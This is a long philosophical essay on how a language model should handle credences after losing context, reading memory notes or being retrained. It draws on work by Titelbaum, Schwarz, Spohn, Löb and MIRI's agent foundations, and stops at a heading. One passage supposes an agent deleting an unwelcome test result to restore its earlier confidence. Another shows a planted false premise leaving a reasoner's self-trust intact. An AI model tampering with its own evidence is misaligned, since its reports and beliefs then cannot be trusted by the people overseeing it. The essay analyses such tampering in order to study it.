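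For a language model with frozen weights, the nearest thing to an ur-prior may be how it responds to evidence when nothing else is in its context. This is an extrapolation, and Meacham lists several rival accounts of what ur-priors are even for people. The model's response with an empty context already reflects its training, so retraining would change both the starting point and the evidence stored in it. The rule is therefore easier to apply to lost context than to altered weights.

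### Linking the credences on either side of a loss

Michael Titelbaum's book *Quitting Certainties* keeps the idea that a reasoner's credences at different times should fit together, but makes the connection work in both directions. Smith (2013), in a review of *Quitting Certainties*, sets out its central rule, Generalized Conditionalization. With P for the credences at one time and Q for those at a later time, it is

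Q(H | everything lost) = P(H | everything gained)

"Everything lost" means all the propositions that the reasoner was certain of at the earlier time but isn't certain of now, joined into one statement. "Everything gained" means the new certainties, joined in the same way. Each statement must have a credence above zero at the time when the reasoner isn't certain of it. If the reasoner has lost nothing, the left side is Q(H), and the rule becomes ordinary conditionalization.

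Take the system in case C just before and just after the result drops out. It has gained nothing and lost the positive result, which we can call R, so

Q(H | R) = P(H) = 0.8

This determines only how the later system would respond if it found the result again. To find its actual credence, we compare it with the system before the test. It was certain of the same things then as it is now, so the rule requires the same credence, 0.6. Smith works through a similar example with a die. Someone has a credence of 1/6 in rolling a six, sees a six, and a year later has forgotten the roll completely. The rule gives 1/6, then 1, then 1/6 again. D'Alfonso (2014), reviewing *Quitting Certainties*, applies the rule to Shangri-La and gets 0.5 on arrival, as before the toss. The rule depends only on what the traveller is certain of, so it makes no difference that the mountain traveller has forgotten nothing.

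In all these examples, the reasoner lacked the evidence at some earlier time. Suppose instead that the test result was part of the system's opening instructions, so the system never had credences without it. The rule still requires Q(H | R) = 0.8 after the loss, but it doesn't determine how likely the system should now think a positive result was. Suppose its credence in H given a negative result is 0.3. Then its credence in H is 0.6 if it thinks a positive result was 60% likely, and 0.75 if it thinks one was 90% likely. The rule allows both, whereas an ur-prior would determine how likely the system should think a positive result was. When only one set of credences is reasonable for each body of evidence, though, the two approaches give essentially the same results.

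Smith's main objection is that people forget gradually. As the memory of the six fades, confidence in it should presumably fall from 1 to 0.99 and so on down. But as soon as the person stops being certain of the six, they are certain of exactly what they were certain of before the roll, so the rule requires their credence to drop straight to 1/6. Titelbaum could reply that they are still certain of something else, such as seeming to remember a six, but that only postpones the drop until this certainty fades too. Jeffrey's rule allows small reductions, but not from a credence of 1, and Smith knew of no framework that could handle both small reductions and the loss of certainty.

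Text leaving a sliding window is much closer to the clean loss that Titelbaum's rule requires, because it is there at one step and gone at the next. The rule is harder to apply to a result that stays in a long context but affects the model less as other material is added, since it is hard to name a certainty the model has lost. Repeated summarizing falls in between. One summary may reduce a figure to "a positive result", and the next may reduce that to "some support".

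### Schwarz's case for keeping the belief

Schwarz (2025) argues in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* that people whose evidence deteriorates should often keep the belief that their earlier, better evidence supported. On this view, people should not always proportion their beliefs to their present evidence.

He doesn't rest this on ordinary forgetting, because you may still have evidence for a belief after you forget why you hold it. Suppose a biologist tells you that frogs have three livers, and years later you believe it without remembering why. If you usually form beliefs about animals for good reasons, having this belief suggests that you once had a good reason for it.

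In Schwarz's main example, you start building an exact duplicate of your brain in a vat on Monday, and on Friday you switch it on. The duplicate has the same experiences and apparent memories as you. If subjects who are the same on the inside have the same evidence, and that evidence doesn't favour one location over the other, then on Friday your evidence leaves an even chance that you are the brain in the vat. Schwarz thinks you should remain confident that you aren't. He admits that most of his examples are far-fetched, but a rough equivalent is easy to arrange for a language model. Anyone can copy a conversation into a second instance, which then has a record of work that it never did.

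Part of his argument is a principle of conservatism, which is roughly that you shouldn't revise a belief in response to information that you rationally regarded as irrelevant to it beforehand. On Monday you didn't think having a duplicate on Friday would be a reason to doubt that you were an ordinary person. If you knew in advance everything you were going to learn, learning it gives you no reason to change your mind. The system in case C likewise knows that it will lose the result, and doesn't regard this as evidence against H.

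He also argues from accuracy, because doubting who you are would foreseeably take you further from the truth. We can put numbers on this for case C by using squared distance from the truth again. At 0.8, the system expects an inaccuracy of

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

if it stays put. If it falls to 0.6, it expects

0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.20

A bookmaker can profit from the fall in confidence as well. In Schwarz's version, you pay $0.90 on Monday for a ticket that pays $1 if you once went to school. By Saturday you are unsure whether you are the newly made duplicate, so you sell the ticket back for $0.60, at a loss of $0.30. The system in case C would likewise buy a ticket on H for $0.80 and sell it for $0.60.

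The argument I find hardest to set aside is about self-deception.

 

Suppose you find a lump in your neck that may be cancer, and would much rather believe that it is a harmless cyst. You could have someone build 100 copies of you, all with harmless cysts. If you always follow your present evidence, you would then be confident that you were one of the copies and therefore healthy. Schwarz thinks no sound rule for belief could let you reassure yourself this way.

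More crudely, an agent that manages its own memory could read a negative result that lowers its credence from 0.6 to 0.3, then delete the result to return to 0.6. This fails if the later system knows that the test was run and that it deletes unwelcome results. It can then infer from the empty record that the result was negative, so its credence should be 0.3.

### When nothing survives to support the belief

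An evidentialist can reply that losing information is bound to make your beliefs less accurate and lose you money, and that this is bad luck rather than bad reasoning. Schwarz answers that nothing in the duplicate-brain case forces you to lose confidence, since you could keep your earlier belief. But case C is different, because once the result is lost, nothing in the system depends on what it was.

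Schwarz gives a closer example. A treasure is equally likely to be in a red, a green or a blue chest. You will see inside the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If you find the treasure in either chest, someone will put you that night into the state you would have been in had that chest been empty. By Wednesday you will seem to remember two empty chests, wherever the treasure is.

Some philosophers count only genuine memories as evidence, which would help with the duplicate brain, since its memories of school are counterfeit. Here, though, their view has the odd result that your credence in blue should rise from 1/3 wherever the treasure is. If it is in the blue chest, both memories are genuine, and your credence in blue should be close to 1. If it is in the red chest, your only genuine memory is of the empty green one, so your credence in blue should be 1/2. It should also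 be 1/2 if the treasure is in the green chest. Schwarz recommends ending at 1/3 for each chest, because you know that your beliefs on Wednesday can't depend on what you saw.

By the same reasoning, the system in case C should end at 0.6. So Schwarz's approach agrees with the other two when no trace of the evidence survives, and differs from them only if the system has some way of keeping the belief.

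Which plan seems best also depends on when the traveller judges it. In a blog post on Shangri-La, Schwarz argues that a traveller who doesn't yet know the route, and wants to be as accurate as possible, should plan to arrive with equal credence in both routes. Measured by squared distance from the truth, that plan has an expected inaccuracy of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a plan to be certain of the mountain route. Once on the mountain path, the traveller will regret the plan and prefer to stay certain. Schwarz considers this ordinary, since people often regret sensible decisions when they learn more.

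He treats tampering with evidence differently from tampering with belief. In *What if I went by the Sea?*, another post on the same site, the guardians give a sea traveller false memories of mountains but leave the traveller's belief about the route alone. The traveller knew that they would remember mountains whichever route they took, so they should disregard those memories and go on believing that they came by sea. A model with frozen weights may have no belief about the route apart from the text it can read. If so, rewriting that text changes both its evidence and its belief. A separate memory file would make it possible again to change one without the other.

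Schwarz also answers the time-slice view, on which past states matter only through their present traces. He says that conditionalization governs how one state should develop into the next, and the earlier state matters because the process starts there. It doesn't require a later self to find its old credences and adopt them. If you see two apples go into an empty box and one come out, you should think that one is left, and he doubts that anyone can explain this without assuming that you retain what you saw first. An ideal reasoner would never forget, but he allows that people, whose capacity is limited, can reasonably discard what they are unlikely to need. The same reasoning applies to a system with a limited context.

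### Deferring to an earlier self

Spohn's full reflection principle covers losses as well as gains. A reasoner should defer to whichever of its two states it considers superior. If the later state has learned something, this gives van Fraassen's Reflection. If the later state has forgotten something or has become confused, the direction reverses:

Q(H | P(H) = r) = r

If the later self supposes that its earlier credence was r, its credence on that supposition should also be r. The earlier self should ignore the later one. This advice is right for the diner, and for the system while it can still read the result.

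A forgetful reasoner usually doesn't know its earlier credence, but the principle still requires its present credence to be the average of the earlier credences it might have had, weighted by how likely it now thinks each was. In case C, suppose the system remembers reading a test result but not what the result was. It gives probability 0.6 to its earlier credence having been 0.8, and probability 0.4 to its having been 0.3. The weighted average is 0.6, so that is the right credence on this principle too, until the system learns which earlier credence it had. If it finds a trustworthy record that its earlier credence was 0.8, and has learned nothing else, it should move to 0.8.

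Spohn leaves the reasoner to judge which state is superior. He thinks every simple change is either for the better or for the worse, and proposes splitting a mixed change into steps. He admits he has no general solution for a reasoner that first forgets something and then learns something else, because neither of its actual states has all the evidence. It would have to work out what it would have believed had it learned the new thing without forgetting the old.

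Combining a recovered credence with later evidence is sometimes easy when the system has the numbers. Suppose its credence is 0.8, based partly on a positive result. It loses that result and its credence falls to 0.6, then an independent negative result lowers it to 0.3. If it now finds a note recording the 0.8, it should update 0.8 on the negative result, which gives 8/15, or about 0.53. But if it wrote the note after reading both results and some further evidence, the 0.8 already includes the negative result, and updating on it again would count it twice. The system can't tell from an undated note alone which of these happened.

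### A credence recorded without its evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* points out that having seen something happen doesn't fully explain how you know about it now, because something has to connect the past seeing with the present belief. In people that connection seems to be memory, but in a system that has lost its context it may be one line in a file, such as "credence in H: 0.8".

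A memory file is fairly similar to a diary through which a former self testifies to a present one, whether or not human memory also works that way. The later system reads a report from a source that had evidence the system now lacks, and has to decide how far to believe it. The following applications to memory files extend the philosophers' principles and don't come from their work.

It makes sense for the reader to defer completely to the writer if the writer had all the reader's relevant evidence and weighed it properly, and if the file preserves the figure correctly. A system with unchanged weights can judge some of these conditions well. It knows how it would have responded to each test result, so it can infer from "0.8" that the result was positive, as the two instances in case D could.

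The file may not be accurate, however. Suppose that with probability 0.9 the software that maintains it preserves the true figure, and otherwise writes 0.8 whatever the result was. In a hundred equally likely possibilities, the result is positive in 60, and H is true in 48 of those. It is negative in the other 40, but the file shows 0.8 in 4 of them, and H is true in 1.2 of those 4. The reader's credence on finding 0.8 should therefore be

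49.2 / 64 ≈ 0.77

If the software preserves the figure only half the time, the answer is about 0.68. If it writes 0.8 every time, the answer is 0.6, because the file is no evidence of the original figure, just as the mountain memories in Shangri-La are no evidence of the route taken.

Du's 2026 survey of agent memory describes a history that software has summarized at least three times within a week. If each of three summaries has the same 0.9 chance of preserving the figure, there is a 0.73 chance that all three do, and the reader's confidence in the figure should be about 0.72. The reader needs to know how many times the history has been summarized, because the line in the file would look the same after one summary as after three.

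Retraining may also give the new version a different starting credence. Suppose the new version would have been at 0.5 before the test, while the old version was at 0.6. If the new version accepts the evidence behind the note but not the old starting point, it should divide the recorded odds of 4 to 1 by the old starting odds of 1.5 to 1. The result is a factor of 8/3, which raises its credence from 0.5 to about 0.73. It can do this only if the note records the starting credence as well as the final one. If the starting credences differ because the old version had seen relevant data that the new one hasn't, the new version would be wrong to discard the part of the old credence that came from that data.

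### When a note entrenches an error

Notes cause the most trouble when a system counts the evidence behind them again. Suppose the file records a probability of 0.8, and the laboratory report it was based on is still in a database. In the next session the system reads the note, retrieves the report and updates on it, reaching 0.91. It saves that figure, and in the following session it updates on the same report again and reaches 0.97. Each update would be correct if the report were new, but the system has only one positive result, so its probability should still be 0.8.

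Summaries like the one in Du's date-format example make this mistake more likely, because a reader can't tell whether a later correction is new or one the summary already covers. A note that gives the source ("one positive result, first run of the test") lets the system recognize the same report if it appears again.

The source also matters if something later discredits the evidence. Suppose the laboratory announces that the sample in the first run was contaminated, which makes the result worthless. A system that can connect its 0.8 to that run should go back to 0.6, but a system that has only the figure can't connect the announcement to it.

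A system that makes the correction can still lose it. It might read the announcement, lower its confidence to 0.6 and fail to update the file. When the announcement drops out of its context, it reads 0.8 in the file and defers to what looks like a better-informed earlier self. Philosophers call the human version of this problem forgotten defeat, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses it alongside forgotten evidence. Spohn's principle would direct the system to the right state if it knew about all its earlier states, but the file records one from before the correction and doesn't show that a better one came later.

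On Hedden's view, it would also be a mistake to trust a note more because the system wrote it. Having the same weights makes the old figure easier to interpret, but the note's writer and reader are also likely to share faults. If the system tends to overrate laboratory reports and raised its credence in H to 0.9 when it should have stopped at 0.8, it will probably reach 0.9 again on a second look, so the agreement is very little evidence about H. A better test would be to have a different model read the original report, or to check how often notes of this kind have turned out right.

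There is a case for Schwarz's policy of keeping the belief if the evidence is gone for good and the file's record is reliable, because returning to 0.6 wastes information that the system could have kept. If the evidence is still available, the system does better to follow the ur-prior rule, starting from its prior and rereading the evidence, because that removes any mistake it made the first time. Du warns that one bad entry can pollute a store for many steps, which is a reason to start again from the prior and reread the evidence occasionally, even when the notes seem fine.

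### Not knowing which stage one is at

A system that has lost part of its context may not know how much time has passed. In case C, its context could be word for word the same before the test as after the result drops out, so it might be unable to tell whether the test has happened yet. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty, because the system could know the whole history of the experiment and still not know where in that history it is.

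Ordinary conditionalization doesn't work well for beliefs whose truth changes over time. In Meacham's example, someone looking at an accurate clock is certain that it is 9:00 and a minute later should be certain that it is 9:01, but conditionalization requires them to stay certain that it is 9:00. According to D'Alfonso, Titelbaum's solution is to replace a claim such as "the result has gone" with an equivalent one whose truth doesn't change, such as "the result had gone by 2 p.m. on Tuesday", and to update on that. The system has to be certain that the two claims are equivalent, which it won't be if it doesn't know the time.

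In case C this does no harm, because the system should be at 0.6 at either stage. It matters when the number of stages or copies depends on which hypothesis is true. Schwarz imagines that you and your friend Pedro go to sleep before someone tosses a coin with a 99 percent chance of heads. On heads, you wake in one of 100 rooms and 99 duplicates of Pedro wake in the others. On tails, there are 99 of you and one Pedro. You wake and find that you aren't Pedro. If you considered yourself equally likely to be in any room, you would expect a 1 percent chance of not being a Pedro on heads and 99 percent on tails. That would cancel the coin's bias and lower your credence in heads to 0.5. Schwarz thinks you should stay at 0.99, since you went to sleep with that credence and have learned nothing you didn't expect. Developers who ran many more instances of a model if H were false would put each instance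 in a similar position.

The Sleeping Beauty problem raises the same difficulty with repeated runs instead of copies. Suppose the developers end the experiment if the test is positive, but clear the context and run the session again from the beginning if it is negative. At the start of a session, the system doesn't know which run it is in. Of a hundred possibilities, 60 have one start and 40 have two, making 140 starts. H is true at 48 of the single starts and 24 of the others, so if every start counts equally, the system's credence in H should be 72/140, or about 0.51. If every possibility counts equally, regardless of its number of starts, the credence should be 0.6. These correspond to the answers of 1/3 and 1/2 for Beauty, and philosophers haven't settled which is right.

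With a counter that survives the clearing, the system wouldn't have to make that choice. If the counter is at 1, the test hasn't been run yet and the system can start at 0.6. If it is at 2, the first result must have been negative and the system should start at 0.3.

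## Trusting a successor one cannot predict

In the cases so far, the system could list the credences it might later have and knew what would lead to each one. A system can't do this for a successor that reasons much better than it does. If it could work out everything the successor would conclude, it could draw those conclusions itself.

This problem belongs to agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized reasoners and decision-makers. Much of the work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that can improve itself and so has to reason about future versions far more intelligent than it is. Under what they call the Vingean principle, the agent can reason about these successors only in abstract terms. Similarly, a club chess player facing a grandmaster can't predict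 the grandmaster's moves but can be fairly sure of losing.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that expected-utility maximization, the usual model of a rational agent, doesn't respect this principle. To calculate the expected value of building a successor, an agent of this kind would have to work out what the successor would do in every situation it might meet. They therefore reviewed work on agents that use formal proofs instead. A proof can show that every action of a certain kind is safe without identifying the one the successor will choose. They doubted that real agents would ever rely entirely on proofs, but thought such agents were the best formal model of abstract reasoning available.

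An agent that modifies itself many times has reason to insist on proof, because small risks add up. If each modification has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, the chance that a million of them all go right is about 0.37.

### Löb's theorem

Agents that rely on proof run into a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Take a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules strong enough to express arithmetic and so to describe T's own proofs. Write T ⊢ S for "T proves S", and □S for the sentence in T's own language which means that T proves S. It would be natural to expect T to prove □S → S for every sentence S, since this only means that whatever T proves is true. Löb showed that T can prove this only for sentences that it can prove anyway:

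if T ⊢ □S → S, then T ⊢ S

The proof uses Kurt Gödel's method of building sentences that refer to themselves. Let L be a sentence that T proves to be equivalent to □L → S, or "if T proves L, then S". If T proves L, then T also proves □L, because any proof in T can be checked within T. From L and □L, it proves S. This argument can be formalized in T, so T ⊢ □L → □S. Assume that T ⊢ □S → S. Combining these gives T ⊢ □L → S, which is equivalent to L, so T proves L. T therefore also proves □L, and hence S.

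If S is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □S → S amounts to the claim that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, T can prove its own consistency only if it also proves that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Why the agent cannot approve its equal

Tiling agents build similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which then do the same. LessWrong's *tiling agents* explains that in a purely logical setting, an agent trusts its successors if it can prove that whatever they conclude will be true. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described how Löb's theorem prevents such a proof, a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle.

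Suppose that an agent acts only when it has a proof in T that the action will achieve its goal, G. It is thinking of building a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T, but finds proofs much faster. The agent can read the successor's program. Write c for "the successor does c", where c is any action open to it. The agent can then prove that the successor will do c only if T proves that this would achieve G:

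c → □(c → G)

To approve the successor, the agent must get from there to the conclusion that doing c really would achieve G. The step it needs is

□(c → G) → (c → G)

This has the form □S → S, so T proves it only if T already proves c → G. The agent would therefore have to prove, separately for each action the successor might take, that the action would achieve the goal. But the successor was supposed to save the agent that work, which the agent can't do anyway under the Vingean principle.

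Adding the missing step to T as a new axiom doesn't help. If the axiom covers only proofs in the old T, the agent still can't approve a successor that uses the enlarged system. If it covers proofs in the enlarged system, then by Löb's theorem that system proves c → G for every action c, including smashing all the equipment.

An agent that reasons in a formal system T can approve a successor that uses a weaker system, if T can prove that the weaker system's conclusions are true. But that successor could only approve one with an even weaker system, so each agent in a chain of self-improving agents would be able to prove less than the one before it.

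### Credences as prices

Human mathematicians trust their future reasoning fairly well without proving it sound. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues aimed to give a computable reasoner the same kind of trust by letting it assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

Standard probability theory leaves no room for such credences. Take the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, and a claim can't be less probable than something that implies it. An ideal Bayesian must therefore be as sure of a true claim about the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner that hasn't calculated the digit would do better to start at about 0.1 and change its mind after thinking for longer, even though it makes no new observation. (Radical probabilists had changes like this in mind.)

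Garrabrant and colleagues treat credences as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A credence of 0.75 on a given day means that the reasoner will buy or sell shares at $0.75 that day. A slow deductive process adds to a list of proven theorems. Traders are programs that take the prices so far as input and place orders. A trader exploits the market if, across all the assignments of truth values that the theorems proven so far leave open, its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains don't.

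Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader spends a limited sum before the process proves the theorem, then gains $0.50 a day forever. A trader can also profit from sentences that the process never proves. If the process proves that at least one of two sentences is true, and their shares cost $0.20 and $0.30, then ten of each cost $5 and are worth at least $10.

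A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to work out its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A reasoner whose credences satisfy the criterion is called a logical inductor. The criterion relaxes the Dutch book standard, under which a bookmaker could exploit anyone who didn't know every logical truth.

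Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to compute such prices. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one large trader. On each day n, it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true, so the total gain over all days is at most $1. Such prices always exist because every trader's orders are required to vary continuously with the prices.

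An inductor that meets the criterion can come to assign high credence to a reliable source's claims before it can check them. Suppose a quick program outputs one true theorem a day, but each theorem takes far longer to prove than the last. The inductor's credence in the theorem produced on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proof is centuries away. If the prices stayed low, a trader could keep buying and collect when the proofs came in, which the criterion rules out. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to begin trusting later ones before he could verify them.

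The inductor comes to trust its own axioms in the same way. For any computable limit on proof length, however fast the limit grows from day to day, it becomes nearly certain that no proof within the limit reaches a contradiction. It therefore becomes confident that any search anyone could carry out would find no contradiction. But by Gödel's theorem the axioms cannot prove that they are consistent for proofs of every length, and the inductor's credence in that general claim never approaches 1.

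### What an inductor expects of its later credences

Let H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on be a series of sentences that an efficient program can write out, one for each day. Write Pₙ for the inductor's credences on day n, Eₙ for the expected value of a quantity according to those credences, and f(n) for some later day, such as 2n. The theorem of no expected net update is then

Pₙ(Hₙ) ≈ Eₙ[P_f(n)(Hₙ)]

where ≈ means that the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. This is the martingale property for a reasoner that learns by thinking.

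To see roughly why it holds, suppose the inductor priced Hₙ at $0.60 while charging $0.75 for a contract that pays whatever a share in Hₙ costs on day f(n). A trader could buy the share, sell the contract and keep the $0.15 difference. On day f(n), it could sell the share at the going price and use the money to settle the contract. If such gaps kept recurring, the trader could gain without limit.

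The coin-toss system also has the martingale property, but a more general theorem excludes cases like that. Let w be a number between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on the prices up to day f(n). Then

Eₙ[1(Hₙ) × w] ≈ Eₙ[P_f(n)(Hₙ) × w]

where 1(Hₙ) is 1 if Hₙ is true and 0 if it is false. For the coin-toss system, choose a w that is 1 when the later credence is 0.7 and 0 when it is 0.5. The left side is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and the right side is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. A logical inductor can't go on expecting to drift like that. Choosing a w that is above zero only when the later credence is close to some value r gives an approximate form of van Fraassen's Reflection.

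Garrabrant and colleagues use a similar choice to derive their self-trust theorem. Let p be a threshold, and let s be 0 if the later credence in Hₙ is p or less, 1 if it exceeds p by more than a small margin δ, and in between a number that rises steadily from 0 to 1. Then

Eₙ[1(Hₙ) × s] ≳ p × Eₙ[s]

where ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to zero as n grows. Dividing both sides by Eₙ[s] gives the rough meaning

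P_now(H | P_later(H) > p) ≳ p

Suppose an inductor now has a credence of 0.2 in H. Conditional on its later credence in H being above 0.95, its current credence in H is at least about 0.95. It doesn't need to know what argument would change its mind.

The rise from 0 to 1 is gradual because some sentences refer to the inductor's own credences. Let H be the sentence "on day f(n), the inductor's credence in this sentence will be below 0.5". If the later credence turns out to be 0.5 or more, H is false, so the inductor's present credence in H, conditional on that, should be 0. A self-trust theorem with a sharp threshold would wrongly require this conditional credence to be at least 0.5.

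The later inductor's probability for H settles extremely close to 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues explain this by imagining a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how confident you are that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will be less than 80 percent confident of this very claim. Becoming surer of the claim makes it false, and becoming more doubtful makes it true. Your confidence ends up so close to 80 percent that you can't tell whether the scanner will measure it as above or below.

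With a gradual threshold at 0.5 and a margin of, say, 0.01, a later credence just above 0.5 gives an s close to 0. Both sides of the inequality are then close to 0, so it still approximately holds. The earlier inductor can therefore correct its later self on the exact threshold and still trust it on everything an efficient trader could detect.

### Where the guarantees stop

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical, partly because these properties hold only in the limit and the known bounds on how soon they emerge are poor. They also prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices change on finitely many days. Its credences for the first million days could therefore be random, and the whole sequence would still satisfy the criterion. A system that faces one fine-tuning run next week can't learn from these theorems whether to trust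 the result.

The theorems also assume a reasoner that has a description of its own algorithm. The inductor learns about its own credences because its language can express claims about what any program will output, including the program that computes those credences, and the deductive process eventually proves what the outputs are. A language model has nothing equivalent, though it might read published accounts of how models like it behave.

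Retraining breaks the assumption that the same program will keep running. (Garrabrant and colleagues don't discuss retraining, so what follows is an extrapolation.) In the theorems, P_f(n) is what the original program outputs on day f(n). If outsiders edit the system before then, its actual later credences, written Q as in the earlier formulas, come from something else. In case B, the system could satisfy the theorem by expecting P_f(n)(H) to average 0.6 if no one interfered, and also know that Q(H) will be 0.95, because the theorem doesn't connect the two numbers.

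An inductor could still form opinions about Q, just as Hardy did about Ramanujan. Suppose that the developers release an edited version every day, that these versions answer a long series of mathematical questions, and that the deductive process later settles those questions. If the edited versions are right more often than the inductor's prices imply, a trader that follows them will make money, and the prices will have to move towards their answers. If the edits are unrelated to the truth, following them earns nothing. The inductor would be treating the edited versions as an outside expert with a track record, much as Hedden recommends. It would have no track record by which to judge a single edit about a question that nobody can settle.

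Outsiders could also tamper with the list of theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor conditioned on an extra sentence is still a logical inductor, now over the original axioms plus that sentence. Suppose someone adds a false sentence H that the original axioms don't refute. The altered reasoner becomes certain of H. It still satisfies every theorem above, so it expects no net change in its credences and trusts its later self as much as the original did. A system's confidence in its future reasoning therefore doesn't rule out that it is reasoning from a planted premise.

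Loss of context violates a different assumption, which is that the deductive process only adds to its list, so an inductor never loses a theorem it has received. The theorems about inductors therefore don't cover the lost test result in case C.

### An agent unsure of its own next move

A logical inductor doesn't choose actions, so its self-trust covers only its beliefs. An agent that builds a successor also has to judge what the successor will do. Other work studies this problem by assuming the agent has unlimited computing power.

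That work starts from Solomonoff induction, an idealized method for predicting a string of bits. As Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) describe it in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, the method treats every program that outputs an infinite string as a hypothesis, and halves a program's prior probability for each extra bit of length. Some programs get stuck in a loop and output nothing more, so the predictor needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that identifies them. But the oracle works only on ordinary programs, and a predictor that uses it isn't one, so Solomonoff induction can't include itself among its hypotheses.

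*Reflective Oracles* (2015) introduces a device, called a reflective oracle, that answers queries about machines that consult the same device. The oracle answers at random when the probability being queried is exactly at the threshold. This avoids a contradiction when a machine queries whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. The machine outputs 1 half the time, so neither answer is wrong. With such an oracle, a predictor could model a world that contains the predictor. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that a related kind of predictor exists, which averages the predictions of machines that can query that average.

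*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes an agent built from a predictor with a reflective oracle. The agent predicts its own future actions as well as its observations. At each step it follows evidential decision theory, choosing the action that would lead it to expect the most reward if it learned it would take that action. It plans only the next action and treats later ones as uncertain.

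AIXI, the usual idealized agent, plans its later actions and assumes it will carry them out. Wyeth illustrates the problem with a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves there.

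The drawback is that such an agent may not trust itself when it should. In Wyeth's example, an agent that is an excellent swimmer wants to get from one island to another. Once in the water, it could choose to swim or to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1 and drowning 0. If the agent thinks there is only a 0.4 chance that it will choose to swim, jumping in has an expected value of 0.4. So it stays where it is and never finds out that it would have swum.

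Wyeth tried to show that enough self-trust solves this. Write ξ for the agent's predictions, and ψπ for the predictions of someone who knows both the true environment, ψ, and the rule by which the agent chooses, π. The self-trust assumption is

ξ ≥ (1 − δ) × ψπ

for some small δ. In other words, the agent is nearly certain that it will go on choosing by its present rule in the environment it is actually in. The proposed theorem was that, with a small enough δ, the agent comes as close as we like to the best possible policy. But Wyeth has since added a note that the theorem is "currently broken", because the agent can undervalue actions that it wouldn't normally take. The note suggests that a different kind of oracle might repair the result, though Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

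Wyeth uses the swimmer to criticize an assumption in an earlier paper, but the example also seems to show this gap. Suppose the agent's rule is to stay on the island, and it is 99 percent sure that it follows that rule. To evaluate jumping, it has to suppose that it jumps. That contradicts the hypothesis it is 99 percent sure of, so its expectations depend entirely on the remaining 1 percent. If it would sink under the hypotheses in that 1 percent, jumping looks worthless, so the agent stays, as it predicted, and misses the better outcome.

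An agent that planned the whole sequence would jump and swim, but it could never learn that something else might control its later actions. A system whose developers may edit its weights has good reason to want to be able to learn this, which means it can't take its own reliability for granted. Wyeth's method gives the self-trust hypothesis extra prior weight but lets later evidence overturn it, though Wyeth finds adjusting the prior by hand clumsy.

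Wyeth considers reflective oracles a reasonable model of agents that reason about others of similar or lower intelligence. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is compatible with this view. It calls AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent approach for agents that are part of the world they reason about, but leaves open how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement, because its computing power is already unlimited. The agent never has to judge a successor that can think of things it can't, which was the problem Fallenstein and Soares started from.

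## Letting the later system decide

An agent that can't foresee what a better reasoner will conclude can still have a preference between choosing now and leaving the choice to that reasoner. On one view, trusting a later self means preferring to let that self choose.

Suppose someone offers the system a gamble that pays 1 if H is true and −1 if it is false. With a credence of 0.6 in H, the system values the gamble at

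0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2

Declining is worth nothing, so if it had to choose today, it would accept. In case A it can instead wait until the developers have trained it on the test result. With probability 0.6 the result is positive, its credence rises to 0.8, and it accepts a gamble then worth 0.6. With probability 0.4 the result is negative, its credence falls to 0.3, and it declines a gamble then worth −0.4. Judged from today, waiting is worth

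0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.36

In 1967 I. J. Good published the theorem that waiting for free information never lowers the expected value of a choice. Huttegger later used it to derive Reflection. In the example, a system that waits could still accept the gamble after either result, which would be worth 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.2, the same as accepting today. If it instead declines after a negative result, it avoids the expected loss of 0.16. More generally, the option that looks best today will still be available after every result, so a later self that picks the best option given the result does at least as well each time. Waiting gains nothing only if one option is best whatever the result.

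*Rational Aversion to Information* (Neth, 2023) explains that Good's claim concerns only what a reasoner can foresee. The system may still accept the gamble after a false positive and lose. The information must also be true, and it must be free, meaning that waiting for it doesn't change the options or their payoffs.

Other kinds of training are worth less. If the developers implant near-certainty in H, the later system will accept the gamble regardless, which is worth 0.2 by the system's present credences, so waiting gains nothing. If they implant disbelief, it will decline, and waiting loses the 0.2. Near-certainty does no harm here only because the system would have accepted anyway. It would also lead to purchases that the system now rejects, as in the example of the $0.70 ticket. Trusting a later self with one choice therefore requires much less than trusting it with every choice.

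### Trust without matching

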